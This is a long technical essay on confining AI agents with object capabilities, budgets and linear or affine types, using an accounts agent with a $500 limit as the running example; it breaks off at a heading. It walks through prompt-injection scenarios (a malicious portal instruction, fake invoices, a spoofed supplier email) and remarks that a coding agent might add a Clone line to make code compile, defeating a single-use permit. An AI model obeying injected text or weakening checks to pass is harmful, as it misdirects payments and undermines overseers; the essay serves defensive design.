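A person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. A helper receives no more authority than its parent. Capabilities can expire or allow a fixed number of uses, and the runtime reserves a use before contacting an outside service. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the service acted, the runtime counts the capability use as used and doesn't retry automatically. The runtime also tracks the sensitivity of data and checks its destination, because permission to use a service does not imply permission to send it secrets.

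Budgets work much like KeyKOS meters. The runtime counts each operation against the budgets of the agent and every agent above it. These budgets cover quantities such as tool calls, processor time and bytes sent. Zhang warns that the counters do not measure money, so they could not enforce the $500 limit as they stand.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, with no language model choosing the actions, and compared it with three simple alternatives and with versions that each lacked one protection:

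| Version | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects carried out | Permitted effects wrongly refused | Tasks that passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 | 33 of 33 |
| Tools called directly | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 13 of 33 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 | 13 of 33 |
| Fixed categories of allowed tools | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 | 13 of 33 |
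| No narrowing of helpers' authority | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 | 32 of 33 |
| No separation of agents' memory names | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 | 31 of 33 |
| No approval at the point of use | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 | 33 of 33 |

The three alternatives are weak comparisons, since Zhang built them without most of the protections under test. The last three rows are more informative. Removing either the limits on helpers or the separation of memory let a few unauthorised effects through, so each blocks some effects that the remaining protections miss. Removing approval let none through, so these tasks don't show whether approval adds any safety.

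Zhang also ran a real model on four kinds of job, three times each. In one, the agent had to issue a single partial refund and ignore a malicious instruction in a customer portal. All 12 runs were safe and completed the job. Twelve runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, a system that failed 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 12.

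Agent libOS is also less like an object-capability system than its terminology suggests. When an agent asks to change a file, it supplies a path, and the runtime checks whether the agent's capabilities cover it. The agent does not have to choose which capability to use, so it still has ambient authority, though on a smaller scale. Zhang accepts that prompt injection can still cause harm within the permissions an agent has.

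Agent libOS differs from KeyKOS most in its trusted base. The KeyKOS kernel controls the machine, and its later version has about 20,000 lines of C. Agent libOS depends on its database, the Python interpreter and the whole host operating system. Tools that an agent writes for itself run in a restricted environment and can reach the runtime only through checked requests, but Zhang doesn't claim that this environment contains every hostile program. If the runtime starts an MCP server on the same machine, that server runs with the host account's full access, and the runtime can't monitor what it does there. Zhang advises anyone who needs stronger isolation to put such parts in containers or small virtual machines.

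## Object capabilities in programs: narrowing, revoking and combining authority

A kernel like KeyKOS controls what passes between programs. But a harness is usually one program, so most kernels treat its code that pays suppliers and its code that reads PDF invoices as a single holder of capabilities. Object-capability languages apply the same rules inside a program. An object is data together with the functions that act on it, and other code needs a reference to the object to call those functions.

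### How an object gets a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, set out the rules in a dissertation on E, a programming language built around them. An object can create another object, which gives it the first reference to the new one. It can receive a reference from its creator when it comes into existence. Or it can receive one later, from an object that already has references to both parties:

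```
bank = connect(credential)   // creation: the harness now holds bank
helper = newHelper(bank)     // endowment: helper starts out with bank
helper.use(mailbox)          // transfer: the harness passes mailbox on
```

Apart from the references that exist when the program starts, an object has no other way to obtain one. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If no reference links two groups of objects, and no third object can reach both, they can never become linked. The factory check in KeyKOS relied on the same fact about programs.

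### What a language has to forbid

Most languages break these rules somewhere. A C++ program can turn a number into a pointer, so it can forge a reference by guessing an address. Java prevents that, but it has global variables that any code can read and change. Two objects with no reference to each other can pass a capability through one of these variables. Java's reflection functions, which inspect a running program, can also switch off the protection on an object's private data. Any Java code can turn a file path into an object that reads, writes or deletes that file, which recreates the problem of Hardy's compiler inside a single program.

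Imports also need a limit, and Miller requires that newly loaded code get only the references its loader supplies. Java does not meet this requirement because certain system names always refer to the real system classes, whatever the loader intended, and some of those classes give access to the outside world.

E's designers could avoid such features from the start, while Joe-E and hardened JavaScript remove them from languages that programmers already use. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) presents a subset of Java and a verifier that checks each source file against it. A program that passes is still ordinary Java. *Hardened JavaScript*, a guide from Agoric, a company that runs financial contracts as programs, covers the JavaScript version.

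| Way around the rules | Joe-E | Hardened JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a reference | Bans methods written in unsafe languages | JavaScript has no way to do it |
| Passing things through shared global state | Global variables must be constant, as must everything they lead to | Freezes the built-in objects and gives each compartment its own global variables |
| Reading private data | Removes the unsafe parts of reflection | Outside code cannot read a function's local variables |
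| Reaching files or the network by name | Allows only an approved part of Java's library | New compartments start without these functions |

Freezing built-in functions matters because JavaScript normally lets any code replace them. In Agoric's example, one library changes the standard function for searching a list. When a password checker elsewhere in the program uses that function to look for old passwords, the altered function sends each new password to an attacker.

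Leaks through errors are harder to anticipate. Suppose a payment fails, and the bank code raises an error that happens to contain a reference to the bank connection. Any code that catches the error then has the connection. Joe-E prevents this by requiring every error, and everything it refers to, to be immutable.

A compartment is a space in which JavaScript code runs with its own global variables. According to *SES*, the documentation for the software that adds these features to ordinary JavaScript, code in a new compartment has no access to the network. It also lacks the clock and the random number generator, which programs could use as covert channels. A harness could use a compartment to run a program that the model wrote (simplified here):

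```
box = new Compartment({ globals: { payAcme } })
box.evaluate(modelCode)
```

The model's program can do arithmetic and call `payAcme`, but it cannot refer to the bank, the mailbox or the disk. It could still run forever. Mettler and colleagues chose not to limit processor time or memory in Joe-E, and a compartment doesn't limit them either, so the harness needs something like a KeyKOS meter.

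### A wrapper that pays one supplier

Suppose `bank` can pay anyone any amount, and the harness wants to let a helper pay only Acme Paper. It can put a small object in between:

```
function supplierPayer(bank, supplier):
    return object with
        pay(amount):
            bank.pay(supplier, amount)

payAcme = supplierPayer(bank, "Acme Paper")
helper.start(payAcme)
```

The helper can call `payAcme.pay(120)`. It can't specify another supplier, because `pay` takes only an amount, and it can't access `bank`, which is private to the wrapper. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation.

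The harness's programmer can invent such a limit without changing the language or the bank's code. Miller contrasts this with systems where only the platform can enforce a new kind of restriction, so a mistake in the restriction exposes everyone. A mistake in `supplierPayer` affects only the people who rely on it and can do no more damage than `bank` allows.

Writing wrappers takes effort, so programmers may skip them and pass on the full capability. Mettler and colleagues suggest that whoever writes an object should also supply useful weaker versions of it. Their example is a queue that comes with a second object that can add items but not remove them. An invoice queue built this way would let the mail reader submit invoices without seeing anyone else's.

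The wrapper could also keep a running total and refuse to go over $500. As with a KeyKOS meter, copying the reference would not raise the limit. The agent could add a second wrapper to let a helper spend at most $100. But the second wrapper would not reserve that $100, so the agent might spend it before the helper does.

### Taking access back

Miller's code for withdrawing a capability, which he based on a design that David Redell published in 1974, creates a forwarder and a switch that share one private variable:

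```
function revocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = object that handles any call by:
        if enabled: pass the call to target, return its answer
        otherwise:  fail
    switch = object with
        off(): enabled = false
    return forwarder, switch
```

The harness gives the helper the forwarder and keeps the switch. When the job ends it calls `switch.off()`, and the helper's reference stops working, along with every copy of it. (Revoking a signed token is harder, because its holder may not have to go through any such forwarder.)

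Switching off the forwarder doesn't revoke references the helper has already obtained through it. If the helper receives a revocable mailbox and calls `mailbox.folder("invoices")`, the call returns a direct reference to the folder, which still works after the mailbox is switched off.

A membrane closes the gap by wrapping everything that crosses it, in either direction, and connecting all the wrappers to one switch:

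```
function membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object that handles any call by:
            if not enabled: fail
            pass the call to x, with each argument wrapped
            return wrap(the answer)
    switch = object with
        off(): enabled = false
    return wrap(target), switch
```

The folder, its messages and their attachments now come back wrapped, and one call to `off()` disables them all. Arguments need wrapping too. If the helper gives the mailbox an unwrapped object to notify about new mail, the two sides can still communicate through that object after `off()` is called. Text and numbers pass through unchanged, since `off()` can't take back an invoice the helper has already read.

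Miller warns that this simple version is too slow for practical use. It also wraps an object again when the object returns to the side it came from. If the helper calls the mailbox to move a message to the invoices folder, the mailbox receives a wrapper around a wrapper instead of its own folder. Calls still reach the folder, but the mailbox may no longer be able to identify it as one of its own. A practical membrane has to keep track of the original objects and unwrap them on the way back.

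### Letting the user's choice grant access

Someone has to decide which capabilities an agent gets to begin with. A powerbox, which Miller lists among the newer capability patterns, gets this decision from something the user does anyway. When a person picks a file in an "Open" dialog, the choice both identifies the file and shows that the person wants the program to use it. A powerbox is a trusted component that displays the dialog and passes on only the chosen item:

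```
function askForInvoice():
    file = showFileDialog()    // trusted code, can see every file
    return readOnly(file)      // the agent receives only this
```

The agent holds a reference to `askForInvoice` but has no access to the disk. It never sees the names of files the user didn't choose. With an approval prompt, by contrast, the user has to judge a request that the agent wrote.

The dialog has to be outside the agent's control, or an attacker could have the agent fake the user's choice. An attacker might still get the agent to open the dialog with a misleading explanation, such as a request for "the missing payroll invoice". Nobody watches the accounts agent as it works, so its powerbox would be useful mainly at the start, when the director picks the mail folder the agent may read and the suppliers it may pay.

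### Combining capabilities

One object can hold several capabilities and expose only what they do together. In Semgrep's example, an object combines a camera, a location sensor, a clock and a signing key, and can only produce signed photographs with a time and place. Its user can't access the raw camera feed or sign anything else.

The accounts agent could have an object that combines the payment capability with the company's own purchase records:

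```
function invoicePayer(bank, orders):
    return object with
        settle(invoiceNumber):
            order = orders.findUnpaid(invoiceNumber)
            bank.pay(order.supplier, order.amount)
            orders.markPaid(order)
```

The agent now chooses only which invoice to settle. An email claiming that Borough Print handles Acme's billing has no effect, because the supplier and the amount come from the order, and the agent can't write to the order records. The fake $90 invoice fails too, unless someone at the company placed an order that matches it. The object gives this protection only if the order records are correct, and it can't pay for anything the company bought without an order.

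### Moving $500 between purses

None of these patterns lets the agent give a helper $100 in such a way that the agent no longer has it. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, showed how to build money that behaves like this out of ordinary objects. A mint creates purses, and purses pass amounts among themselves. The following simplifies Agoric's JavaScript version, which takes about 30 lines:

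```
function makeMint():
    balances = private table of purses and their amounts
    function newPurse(start):
        purse = object with
            deposit(amount, source):
                fail unless amount is a whole number, 0 or more
                fail unless source is in balances with at least amount
                balances[source] -= amount
                balances[purse]  += amount
            withdraw(amount):
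                p = newPurse(0)
                p.deposit(amount, purse)
                return p
        balances[purse] = start
        return purse
    return object with newPurse
```

The harness keeps the mint and gives the agent a purse containing $500. To pay a supplier, the agent or a helper withdraws the amount into a new purse and gives that purse to the harness's payment code. The payment code deposits the money in its own purse and only then instructs the bank to pay the supplier.

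| Step | Agent | Helper A | Helper B | Payment code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness creates the agent's purse | $500 | – | – | $0 | $500 |
| The agent gives A $200 and B $100 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $0 | $500 |
| A pays Acme $120 | $200 | $80 | $100 | $120 | $500 |
| B tries to pay $150 and fails | $200 | $80 | $100 | $120 | $500 |

The total stays the same because every deposit subtracts an amount from one purse and adds the same amount to another, and every purse created for a withdrawal starts empty. Only the mint can create a purse with money already in it. No balance can fall below zero, so the payment code can never collect more than $500. A reviewer can check this by reading only the mint's code, no matter how many agents use it or what they do. A fake purse fails because it isn't in the mint's private table.

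In E's version, each purse keeps its own balance instead of relying on a shared table, and can hand over a sealed box containing a function that reduces that balance. The *Brands* documentation for Monte, a language descended from E, explains that only the matching unsealer can open such a box. Purses from the same mint share an unsealer, so they can take money from one another and reject imitations.

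Anyone can copy a reference to a purse, but this doesn't copy the money. If both helpers hold the same $100 purse, they can spend only $100 between them. Copying does affect who owns the money, because when the agent withdraws $100 for a helper, the agent receives the new purse and can keep a reference to it after passing it on. So the helper should move the money at once into another purse that only the helper holds. If the agent has already emptied the first purse, the transfer fails and the helper finds out immediately.

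A mint therefore prevents duplication and bounds use without linear types, by checking each transfer as the program runs. A program that tries to spend the same $120 twice makes one payment and then fails, so the error appears later than it would with an affine voucher.

The mint also needs the two changes in `deposit` to happen together. If two deposits from one purse ran at the same moment, both might pass the balance check before either subtracted anything. JavaScript avoids this within a single program because it finishes one event before starting the next, as Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh explain in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*. Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* describes a mint that works through delayed messages instead. This mint was written for Goblins, a Spritely Institute library that also includes a simple version of the original mint.

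The bank will still accept a payment of any size, so the limit holds only if the payment code has the sole reference to the bank. The patterns can also interfere with one another. If a helper holds its purse through the simple membrane above, the mint receives a wrapper instead of the purse itself. The wrapper isn't in the table, so the mint rejects a genuine payment.

### What the style costs

Code that can't reach the bank by name has to receive it from its caller. If the function that pays an invoice is five calls deep, all five functions need an extra parameter, and adding a new resource can mean changing each of them. Many programmers already pass resources this way to make testing easier, but Mettler and colleagues thought the greatest difficulty with Joe-E was that few programmers know how to design a system around capabilities. They suggested that an expert could design the interfaces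 and leave others to fill in the modules. They found the language's restrictions manageable in two projects, one of which was a web server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java. But they had designed the language, so this is weak evidence about how other programmers would manage.

Existing libraries are a bigger obstacle. Most Java code is not valid Joe-E, and someone has to go through Java's own library to decide which functions are safe. One function returns the folder that contains a given file, so a program with access to a single file could call it repeatedly to reach the disk's top folder. Another opens a named file inside a given folder, but if no folder is given, it accepts any path on the machine. A security review of E found that its developers had accidentally allowed several unsafe functions. Mettler and colleagues called this vetting process a substantial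 weakness of their approach and said they might have made similar mistakes.

*SES* reports that most JavaScript libraries can run in the hardened version, although some that modify the built-in objects fail. But according to Endo, the open-source project behind the software, most libraries rely on global variables for powerful functions such as network access. A companion tool, LavaMoat, gives each library its own compartment and a written policy listing what it may use. It drafts the policy from what the library's code appears to need. This saves a great deal of rewriting, but if a library already contains malicious network code, the draft could grant it network access, and a person would have to notice.

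It can also be hard to see what a set of objects can do together. Miller distinguishes permission, which is a direct reference, from authority, which can also be indirect. The helper with `payAcme` has no permission to use `bank` but has the authority to make it pay Acme. A list of everything with a reference to `bank` would include the wrapper but not the helper. Miller notes that such lists become useless even when nobody is malicious or careless, because it is good practice to put wrappers between objects and the code that uses them.

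Following the references from object to object gives a safe answer but a crude one, since it assumes that every object passes on whatever it can. By that measure the helper might get full control of the bank. Reading the wrapper's code gives a tighter limit:

actual authority ⊆ limit from references and known code ⊆ limit from references alone

A reviewer should assume that a model may use every reference it holds in any possible way. The wrappers are a few lines each, so the reviewer can read them when there are few, but a large harness may have hundreds of objects that call one another. Scala's tracked capabilities address this by having the compiler record what each object can reach.

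### Uses in current software

Companies already use hardened JavaScript to confine code they don't trust. According to *SES*, Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask rely on hardened JavaScript for purposes that include running other people's plugins and contracts. Endo extends object references across a network, and its plugin system confines each plugin. These uses resemble giving tools to an agent, but the programs involved are ordinary code.

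For agents, Cloudflare's sandbox follows part of the style, but each of its objects covers a whole MCP server unless someone adds a wrapper.

The IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft internet standard from September, would treat an agent's spending power much like a purse. When an agent delegates, it transfers part of its balance, and the shares it hands out can't total more than it had. As with the mint, this depends on a single authoritative record of the balances. The draft does not protect against spending the same money twice in separate systems.

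In January 2026 Semgrep proposed adding capabilities to A2A, a protocol that lets agents give each other work. An agent would request access for one task, such as reading the first quarter's reports for the next few minutes. The server would issue a capability and refuse any call outside it. The agent could also ask for a narrower capability to give to a helper. Each call would still include a file path alongside the capability's identifier, so the file's name and the permission to use it would remain separate. But the caller would at least state which permission it meant to use, as programs could with the system call that Hardy's team added at Tymshare.

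Semgrep expects the change to take three phases. Servers would first advertise capabilities that clients may ignore, then accept capabilities without requiring them, and finally reject calls that lack one. Until the last phase, a call without a capability would still get the old, broad access.

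## Linear types, affine types and Rust ownership: stopping a right from being copied

Anyone can copy a reference to a purse, so the mint has to check the balance at every transfer. Linear and affine types prevent the copying, and the compiler checks this before the program runs. The rule behind them comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987.

### Logic without free copies

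In ordinary logic, a proof can use the same fact any number of times. *A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) contrasts facts with food, such as a cake, which you can eat only once.

Logicians write Γ ⊢ B to mean that B follows from a list of assumptions Γ. When they write a rule, a horizontal line means that if the statement above it holds, so does the one below. Two rules of ordinary logic make assumptions free to use:

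```
Γ, A, A ⊢ B                      Γ ⊢ B
-----------  contraction       ---------  weakening
Γ, A ⊢ B                       Γ, A ⊢ B
```

Girard (1987) created linear logic by removing two rules, contraction and weakening. Contraction turns a proof that needs A twice into one that needs it only once, which amounts to copying A. Weakening effectively throws A away by adding it as an assumption that the proof never uses.

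The same rules can govern a program, with the assumptions as the variables it may use and the conclusion as the type of its result. Philip Wadler proposed such a type system in *Linear types can change the world!* (1990). According to its abstract on Wadler's *Linear Logic* page, values of a linear type are like the world because a program can neither duplicate nor destroy them.

### Why the second payment has no type

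Suppose `pay` has the type Permit ⊸ Receipt, which means that it uses up a permit and returns a receipt. The rule for calling a function is:

```
Γ ⊢ f : A ⊸ B      Δ ⊢ x : A
-----------------------------  application
Γ, Δ ⊢ f(x) : B
```

Γ and Δ can't share a variable. The rule therefore splits the program's variables into two groups, one for working out the function and one for working out its argument. The rule for building a pair, written A ⊗ B, splits them in the same way:

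```
Γ ⊢ x : A      Δ ⊢ y : B
-------------------------  pair
Γ, Δ ⊢ (x, y) : A ⊗ B
```

Now suppose a program has one permit, `p`, and tries to pay twice. To keep the example short, assume that the function `pay` itself is reusable. The compiler works backwards from the program it has to check:

```
1.  p : Permit ⊢ (pay(p), pay(p)) : Receipt ⊗ Receipt    the goal
2.  p : Permit ⊢ pay(p) : Receipt                        left half takes p: works
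3.             ⊢ pay(p) : Receipt                        right half has nothing left
4.             ⊢ p : Permit                              needed for line 3: no rule gives this
```

If `p` goes to the right half instead, the left half fails. Contraction would let the compiler start with two permits, use one in each half and then merge them into one. Without that rule, the program has no type, so the compiler rejects it.

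A language in which nothing was reusable would be hard to work with, so Girard added a marker, written "!", that restores both rules (copying and discarding) for chosen assumptions. In *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings*, Bagrel (2025) explains that T ⊸ T ⊗ T, which would copy any value, can't be derived, but !T ⊸ T ⊗ T can. A program can't make its own permit reusable by adding the marker, because it may mark a value only if everything the value depends on is already reusable.

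Linear logic also separates two meanings of "and" that ordinary logic treats as the same. A ⊗ B provides both A and B, while A & B provides a choice of one. A permit of type "pay Acme & pay Borough" would let the accounts agent choose which of the two suppliers to pay, but not pay both.

Affine types drop contraction and keep weakening:

| Type | Can the program copy the value? | Can it discard the value? | Number of uses |
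|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Any |
| Affine | No | Yes | At most one |
| Linear | No | No | Exactly one |

The double payment failed for lack of contraction, so an affine type is enough to prevent it.

A loop can run one line many times, so a compiler can't ensure that a value is used only once just by counting how often its name appears in the code. *Introducing Austral*, an article about a small language with linear types, gives rules that cover this. If a program creates a linear value before an "if" statement, it must use the value once in every branch or in none of them. If it creates the value before a loop, the loop can't use it up. A loop that would make a hundred payments with one permit therefore fails to compile. Putting the permit inside a record doesn't avoid these rules, because any record that contains a linear value is also linear.

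### The same error in Rust

Rust is a widely used language whose types are close to affine. *Rusty Types for Solid Safety* (Benitez, 2016) traces Rust's rules to linear types and several related ideas developed over 25 years. Rust uses these rules mainly to prevent memory errors, but they can also stop a permit from being copied.

Under Rust's ownership rule, each value has one owner. Passing a value to a function normally moves it, and the old owner can no longer use it. A library for the accounts agent could define a permit like this:

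```rust
pub struct Permit { supplier: String, amount: u32 }   // private fields

pub fn pay(permit: Permit) { /* instruct the bank */ }
```

Code outside the library can't build a `Permit` because the fields are private, so it has to get one from the library. Suppose a program gets one and tries to use it twice:

```rust
let permit = issue("Acme Paper", 120);
pay(permit);
pay(permit);
```

Ferrous Systems, a company that teaches Rust, shows the compiler's full response to a program that passes one string twice. For the permit, the main part would be:

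```
error[E0382]: use of moved value: `permit`
2 | pay(permit);
  |     ------ value moved here
3 | pay(permit);
  |     ^^^^^^ value used here after move
```

In the string example, the compiler also suggests two fixes, changing the function so that it only borrows the value or cloning the value, and either would defeat the purpose of a permit. Rust's *Error code E0382* explains that programs can clone most types in the standard library, and that Rust copies numbers automatically. `Permit` can't be cloned because its author left that feature out, but adding it takes one line. A small change to the program above would then let it pay Acme twice without a compiler error. An AI coding agent trying to make a program compile might well add that line if it can edit the library, so the library has to be part of the trusted base.

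Rust also has a type, `Rc`, that gives a value several owners. Two helpers could share a permit this way, but neither could pass it to `pay` while the other still held a share, because `pay` needs sole ownership.

### Lending a permit

Sometimes a function needs only to look at a permit. In Rust it can borrow the value, which the `&` sign indicates:

```rust
fn describe(permit: &Permit) -> String { /* ... */ }   // borrows
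fn pay(permit: Permit) { /* ... */ }                   // takes ownership

describe(&permit);   // allowed
describe(&permit);   // allowed again
pay(permit);         // allowed, and no further use is possible
```

A program can borrow a permit any number of times. If the library's author had written `pay(permit: &Permit)`, the program could have made a hundred payments with one permit. Rust enforces single use only if every function that exercises the right takes ownership of the permit.

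A borrower can't turn its access into ownership. The compiler rejects a program that borrows a value and then calls a function that would use it up, as Rust's *Error code E0507* explains. Under the same rule, a function that holds the permit and can run more than once can't transfer ownership of the permit. The owner also can't move a value while a borrow of it is still needed, according to Rust's *Error code E0505*.

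Borrowing is a form of attenuation. *Introducing Austral* treats ownership as the highest level of permission, because an owner can destroy the value, and treats a read-only borrow as a lower level. A mutable borrow, written `&mut`, is between the two and lets the borrower change the value. According to Benitez, a value can have either one mutable borrow or any number of read-only borrows at any moment.

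Mutable borrows are risky for permits. The borrower can't take the value and leave nothing behind, but it can put another value of the same type in its place:

```rust
fn helper(lent: &mut Permit, mine: Permit) {
    let taken = std::mem::replace(lent, mine);
    pay(taken);
}
```

If `mine` is a permit for $1 and `lent` is one for $120, the helper spends the $120 and leaves its lender with $1. The compiler accepts the program because it hasn't copied anything. A lender can avoid this by using only read-only borrows.

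### Austral's root capability

In Rust, a permit is something a programmer adds to a language that already lets code reach files and the network. Austral's designer made linear capabilities the normal way to reach anything outside the program. *How Capabilities Work in Austral* describes how they form a hierarchy. The program's first function receives a root capability, which stands for every permission the program could have. Other functions use it to create narrower capabilities:

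```
function main(root: RootCapability): ExitCode is
    let net: NetworkCapability := acquireNetwork(&!root);
    surrenderRoot(root);
    fetchInvoices(net);
    return ExitSuccess();
end;
```

Here `fetchInvoices` receives only the network capability, so it can't open a file. It can use the capability, pass it on or destroy it, but can't keep it after passing it on. Austral has no global variables, so the function can't store the capability in one for other code to use.

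A program can give up a broad capability to get a narrower one. *Introducing Austral* sketches a file library in which a function takes the path to a folder and returns the path to something inside it. The caller loses the folder's path and cannot recover it from the narrower one. With the wrappers in JavaScript or E, whoever creates the weaker capability usually keeps the stronger one.

Linearity stops a program from copying a capability, but not from obtaining another. A program with access to the root can call `acquireNetwork` twice and get two network capabilities. This is harmless if a web server and a database client each need one. But if a function issued a $500 payment capability on request, calling it twice would release $1,000. The designer's workaround makes the function take the root and return it only when the program gives up the new capability. This allows only one such capability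 at a time, so in practice he relies on programmers' discipline. A harness for the accounts agent could avoid the problem by issuing one payment capability and giving up the root before any other code runs.

The code in Austral's compiler that checks linear values and borrowing is under 600 lines long. Rust's equivalent does more but is much harder to review, which matters because everything else relies on this check. But Austral has far fewer libraries than Rust, and *Introducing Austral* described it as mature enough for simple programs.

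### Handles in WebAssembly

An agent's tools may be written by many authors in different languages, so a harness can't rely on every author's compiler to enforce ownership rules. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run in a sandbox. Its component model, a standard for connecting these programs, applies ownership rules between them while they run.

The standard calls something that only one side implements a resource, as Bytecode Alliance's *Using WIT resources* explains. The other side receives a handle, a number that stands for the resource. The interface specifies whether each function takes ownership of a handle or borrows it:

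```
resource permit { amount: func() -> u32; }

describe: func(p: borrow<permit>) -> string;
pay: func(p: own<permit>);
```

When a program calls `pay`, the handle leaves the program's table, so a second call with the same handle number fails. According to its documentation, Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, guarantees that a program in the sandbox can't forge a handle. A harness could keep the same kind of table of numbered capabilities for a model.

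This protection takes effect while the program runs, whereas Rust checks ownership when the program is compiled. A program that breaks the rules therefore stops partway through, perhaps after making other payments. In March 2025, a programmer whose C++ component ran under Wasmtime reported the error "borrow handles still remain at the end of the call". A maintainer replied that the generated code for Rust and JavaScript meets such requirements automatically, while C programmers have to meet them by hand, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2025).

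The harness itself can also lose Rust's protection if it uses Wasmtime's general-purpose handle, which Rust allows programs to copy freely. According to the Wasmtime documentation, programmers should not use such a handle after transferring ownership, but the compiler doesn't enforce this rule.

### Rights and duties

A permit to pay is a right, so an affine type fits it, as with the payment voucher. Duties such as recording a payment call for linear types, because a program that forgets to record a payment leaves the accounts wrong.

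Rust can't enforce duties of this kind. *Linearity and Control* points out that Rust guarantees a program won't both commit and abort a database transaction, but not that it will do either. A programmer can attach clean-up code that normally runs when a value goes out of scope, but Rust doesn't guarantee that it will run.

A language with both kinds of type could combine them for the accounts agent:

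```
pay    : Permit ⊸ Receipt      // Permit is affine: use it or let it lapse
record : Receipt ⊸ ()          // Receipt is linear: the program must record it
```

The compiler would then reject any program that paid a supplier and dropped the receipt.

This guarantee is conditional. GHC's *Linear types*, the documentation for an experimental Haskell feature, defines a linear function as one that consumes its argument exactly once if the caller consumes its result exactly once. If the program pays Acme and then loops forever, or the machine loses power, the caller never consumes the result and no record appears. The harness should therefore record the intended payment before it contacts the bank.

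Roberg, in *Linear Types for Agent Safety*, applies linear types to agents directly. In his proposal, which he wrote with Claude, an agent needs a token for each thing it may do, and the type of its task lists them all:

```
analyze_logs : FileRead(./logs) ⊗ Budget(1000) → Report
```

This agent can read one folder and use 1,000 units of computing, but it can't write files because it has no token for that. Each operation also produces a linear proof that it happened, so the agent has to pass that proof to the audit log. Roberg would apply the rules at four levels of strictness. A small core, written by people and formally verified, would control the real files and keys. Agents whose code people had reviewed could duplicate tokens, with a record of every copy. Code straight from a model could not duplicate them. For code that a compiler can't check, the system would track tokens as it runs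 and shut down any agent that reused one.

The post is a proposal and reports no implementation or test. A linear type suits the audit proof but not the budget. If the agent finishes after using 600 units, a strictly linear system won't let it drop the other 400, and the type above gives it no way to return them. An affine budget would avoid this. The file token has a similar problem, since an agent that uses it to read one log has no token left for the next, unless each read returns the token.

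Roberg also writes that the type system would reject any program that could exceed its budget. For that, the compiler would need to know the most each call could use, because the actual amount often depends on the result, such as the length of a reply. Without those limits, something has to keep count as the program runs. He is right that injected text can't create extra tokens if the core works correctly. His stronger claim, that an agent with the right type is "safe by construction", doesn't follow, because an attacker can still persuade the agent to use a valid permit on a fake invoice.

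### Rust code can ignore the permit

Rust can stop a program from using a permit twice, but it doesn't require a permit for anything else. Any function in a Rust program can do this:

```rust
let mail = std::fs::File::open("/home/director/mail")?;
```

A call to open a file succeeds if the user running the program can open that file, so a function whose type includes only a $120 permit could still read the director's mail and send it to an attacker. The permit can't be copied, but it doesn't bring the program any closer to least privilege.

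The library cap-std offers a partial remedy. It provides versions of Rust's file and network functions that work through capabilities. Its `Dir` type represents an open folder, as cap-std's *Crate cap_std* explains, and a program opens files relative to it:

```rust
fn read_invoice(dir: &Dir) {
    dir.open("invoice-4411.pdf");    // allowed
    dir.open("../payroll.xlsx");     // refused: leads outside the folder
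}
```

The library also blocks links inside the folder that point to files outside it, which a hand-written check can easily miss. Its `Pool` type similarly restricts access to network addresses. To get the first `Dir`, a program usually has to call `ambient_authority`, so a reviewer can search for that name to find where the program gains access.

This helps programmers limit their own code, but it doesn't confine code from a hostile author, who can use the standard library instead. According to its documentation, cap-std is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code.

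Tock, a Rust operating system for small devices, splits its kernel into a trusted core and a set of drivers and other extensions. Only the core may use Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which turns off some of the compiler's checks. Sensitive kernel functions, such as those that stop or restart a program, require a token from the caller. The token holds no data, and Rust allows only code that can use `unsafe` to define one. An extension therefore has to receive its token from the trusted code that sets up the device. The functions only borrow the token, so it controls who may call them but not how often.

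Tock's approach depends on banning `unsafe`, because with it a program can copy the memory of any value:

```rust
let copy = unsafe { std::ptr::read(&permit) };
pay(permit);
pay(copy);        // the compiler accepts this
```

A harness can tell the compiler to reject a model's program if it contains the `unsafe` keyword. The program will still depend on libraries that use `unsafe` internally, and someone has to trust those. Compiling can also be dangerous, since a Rust package may include a script that runs on the machine that builds it.

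Austral has a similar weakness. A module can call functions written in other languages, which Austral's compiler can't check, as long as the author marks the module as unsafe. Reviewers can then concentrate on the marked modules. *How Capabilities Work in Austral* calls the improvement in safety "only partial" and suggests a stricter version in which unsafe operations would also need a capability. Even a function that computes a sine might then need a capability if it came from an outside library.

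### The wrapper and the bytes inside it

Suppose the company's bank accepts an access key, a string of characters. A programmer might put the key in a type that can't be cloned:

```rust
pub struct BankKey(String);

impl BankKey {
    pub fn text(&self) -> &str { &self.0 }
}

let first  = key.text().to_string();
let second = key.text().to_string();
```

There is still only one `BankKey`, so the compiler reports no error. But the program now has two ordinary strings that each work at the bank, and it can save, print or email them. The type prevents copying of the wrapper but not of the string inside it, and the bank checks only the string.

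Hawblitzel (2005), in *Linear Types for Aliased Resources (Extended Version)*, describes a technique that makes the distinction explicit. Opening a file returns two things. One is a handle, which the program can copy freely and which exists when it runs. The other is a linear capability, which exists only for the compiler:

```
open  : string → ∃ρ. ρ cap ⊗ ρ handle
close : ∀ρ. ρ cap ⊗ ρ handle → ()
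```

The symbol ρ ties each handle to its own capability. Closing the file requires both and uses up the capability, so any remaining copies of the handle are then useless. The compiler erases the capabilities after checking the program, so they use no memory or time when it runs.

This works well inside a program that the compiler has checked in full. It can't prevent copying when the program calls a bank on another machine, because the part that nobody could copy no longer exists when the program sends its request. The program can send only the handle, which anyone can copy.

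The harness can narrow the gap by removing the `text` function and not sharing the key with the agent's program. The program would then hold a permit that contains no secret and can only be used to request one payment from the harness. Copying the permit's bytes would not help an attacker, because the harness accepts only the original permit. The harness still sends the key over the network whenever it pays, so if something must work only once at the bank, the bank has to refuse the second use.

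### Requests from a model

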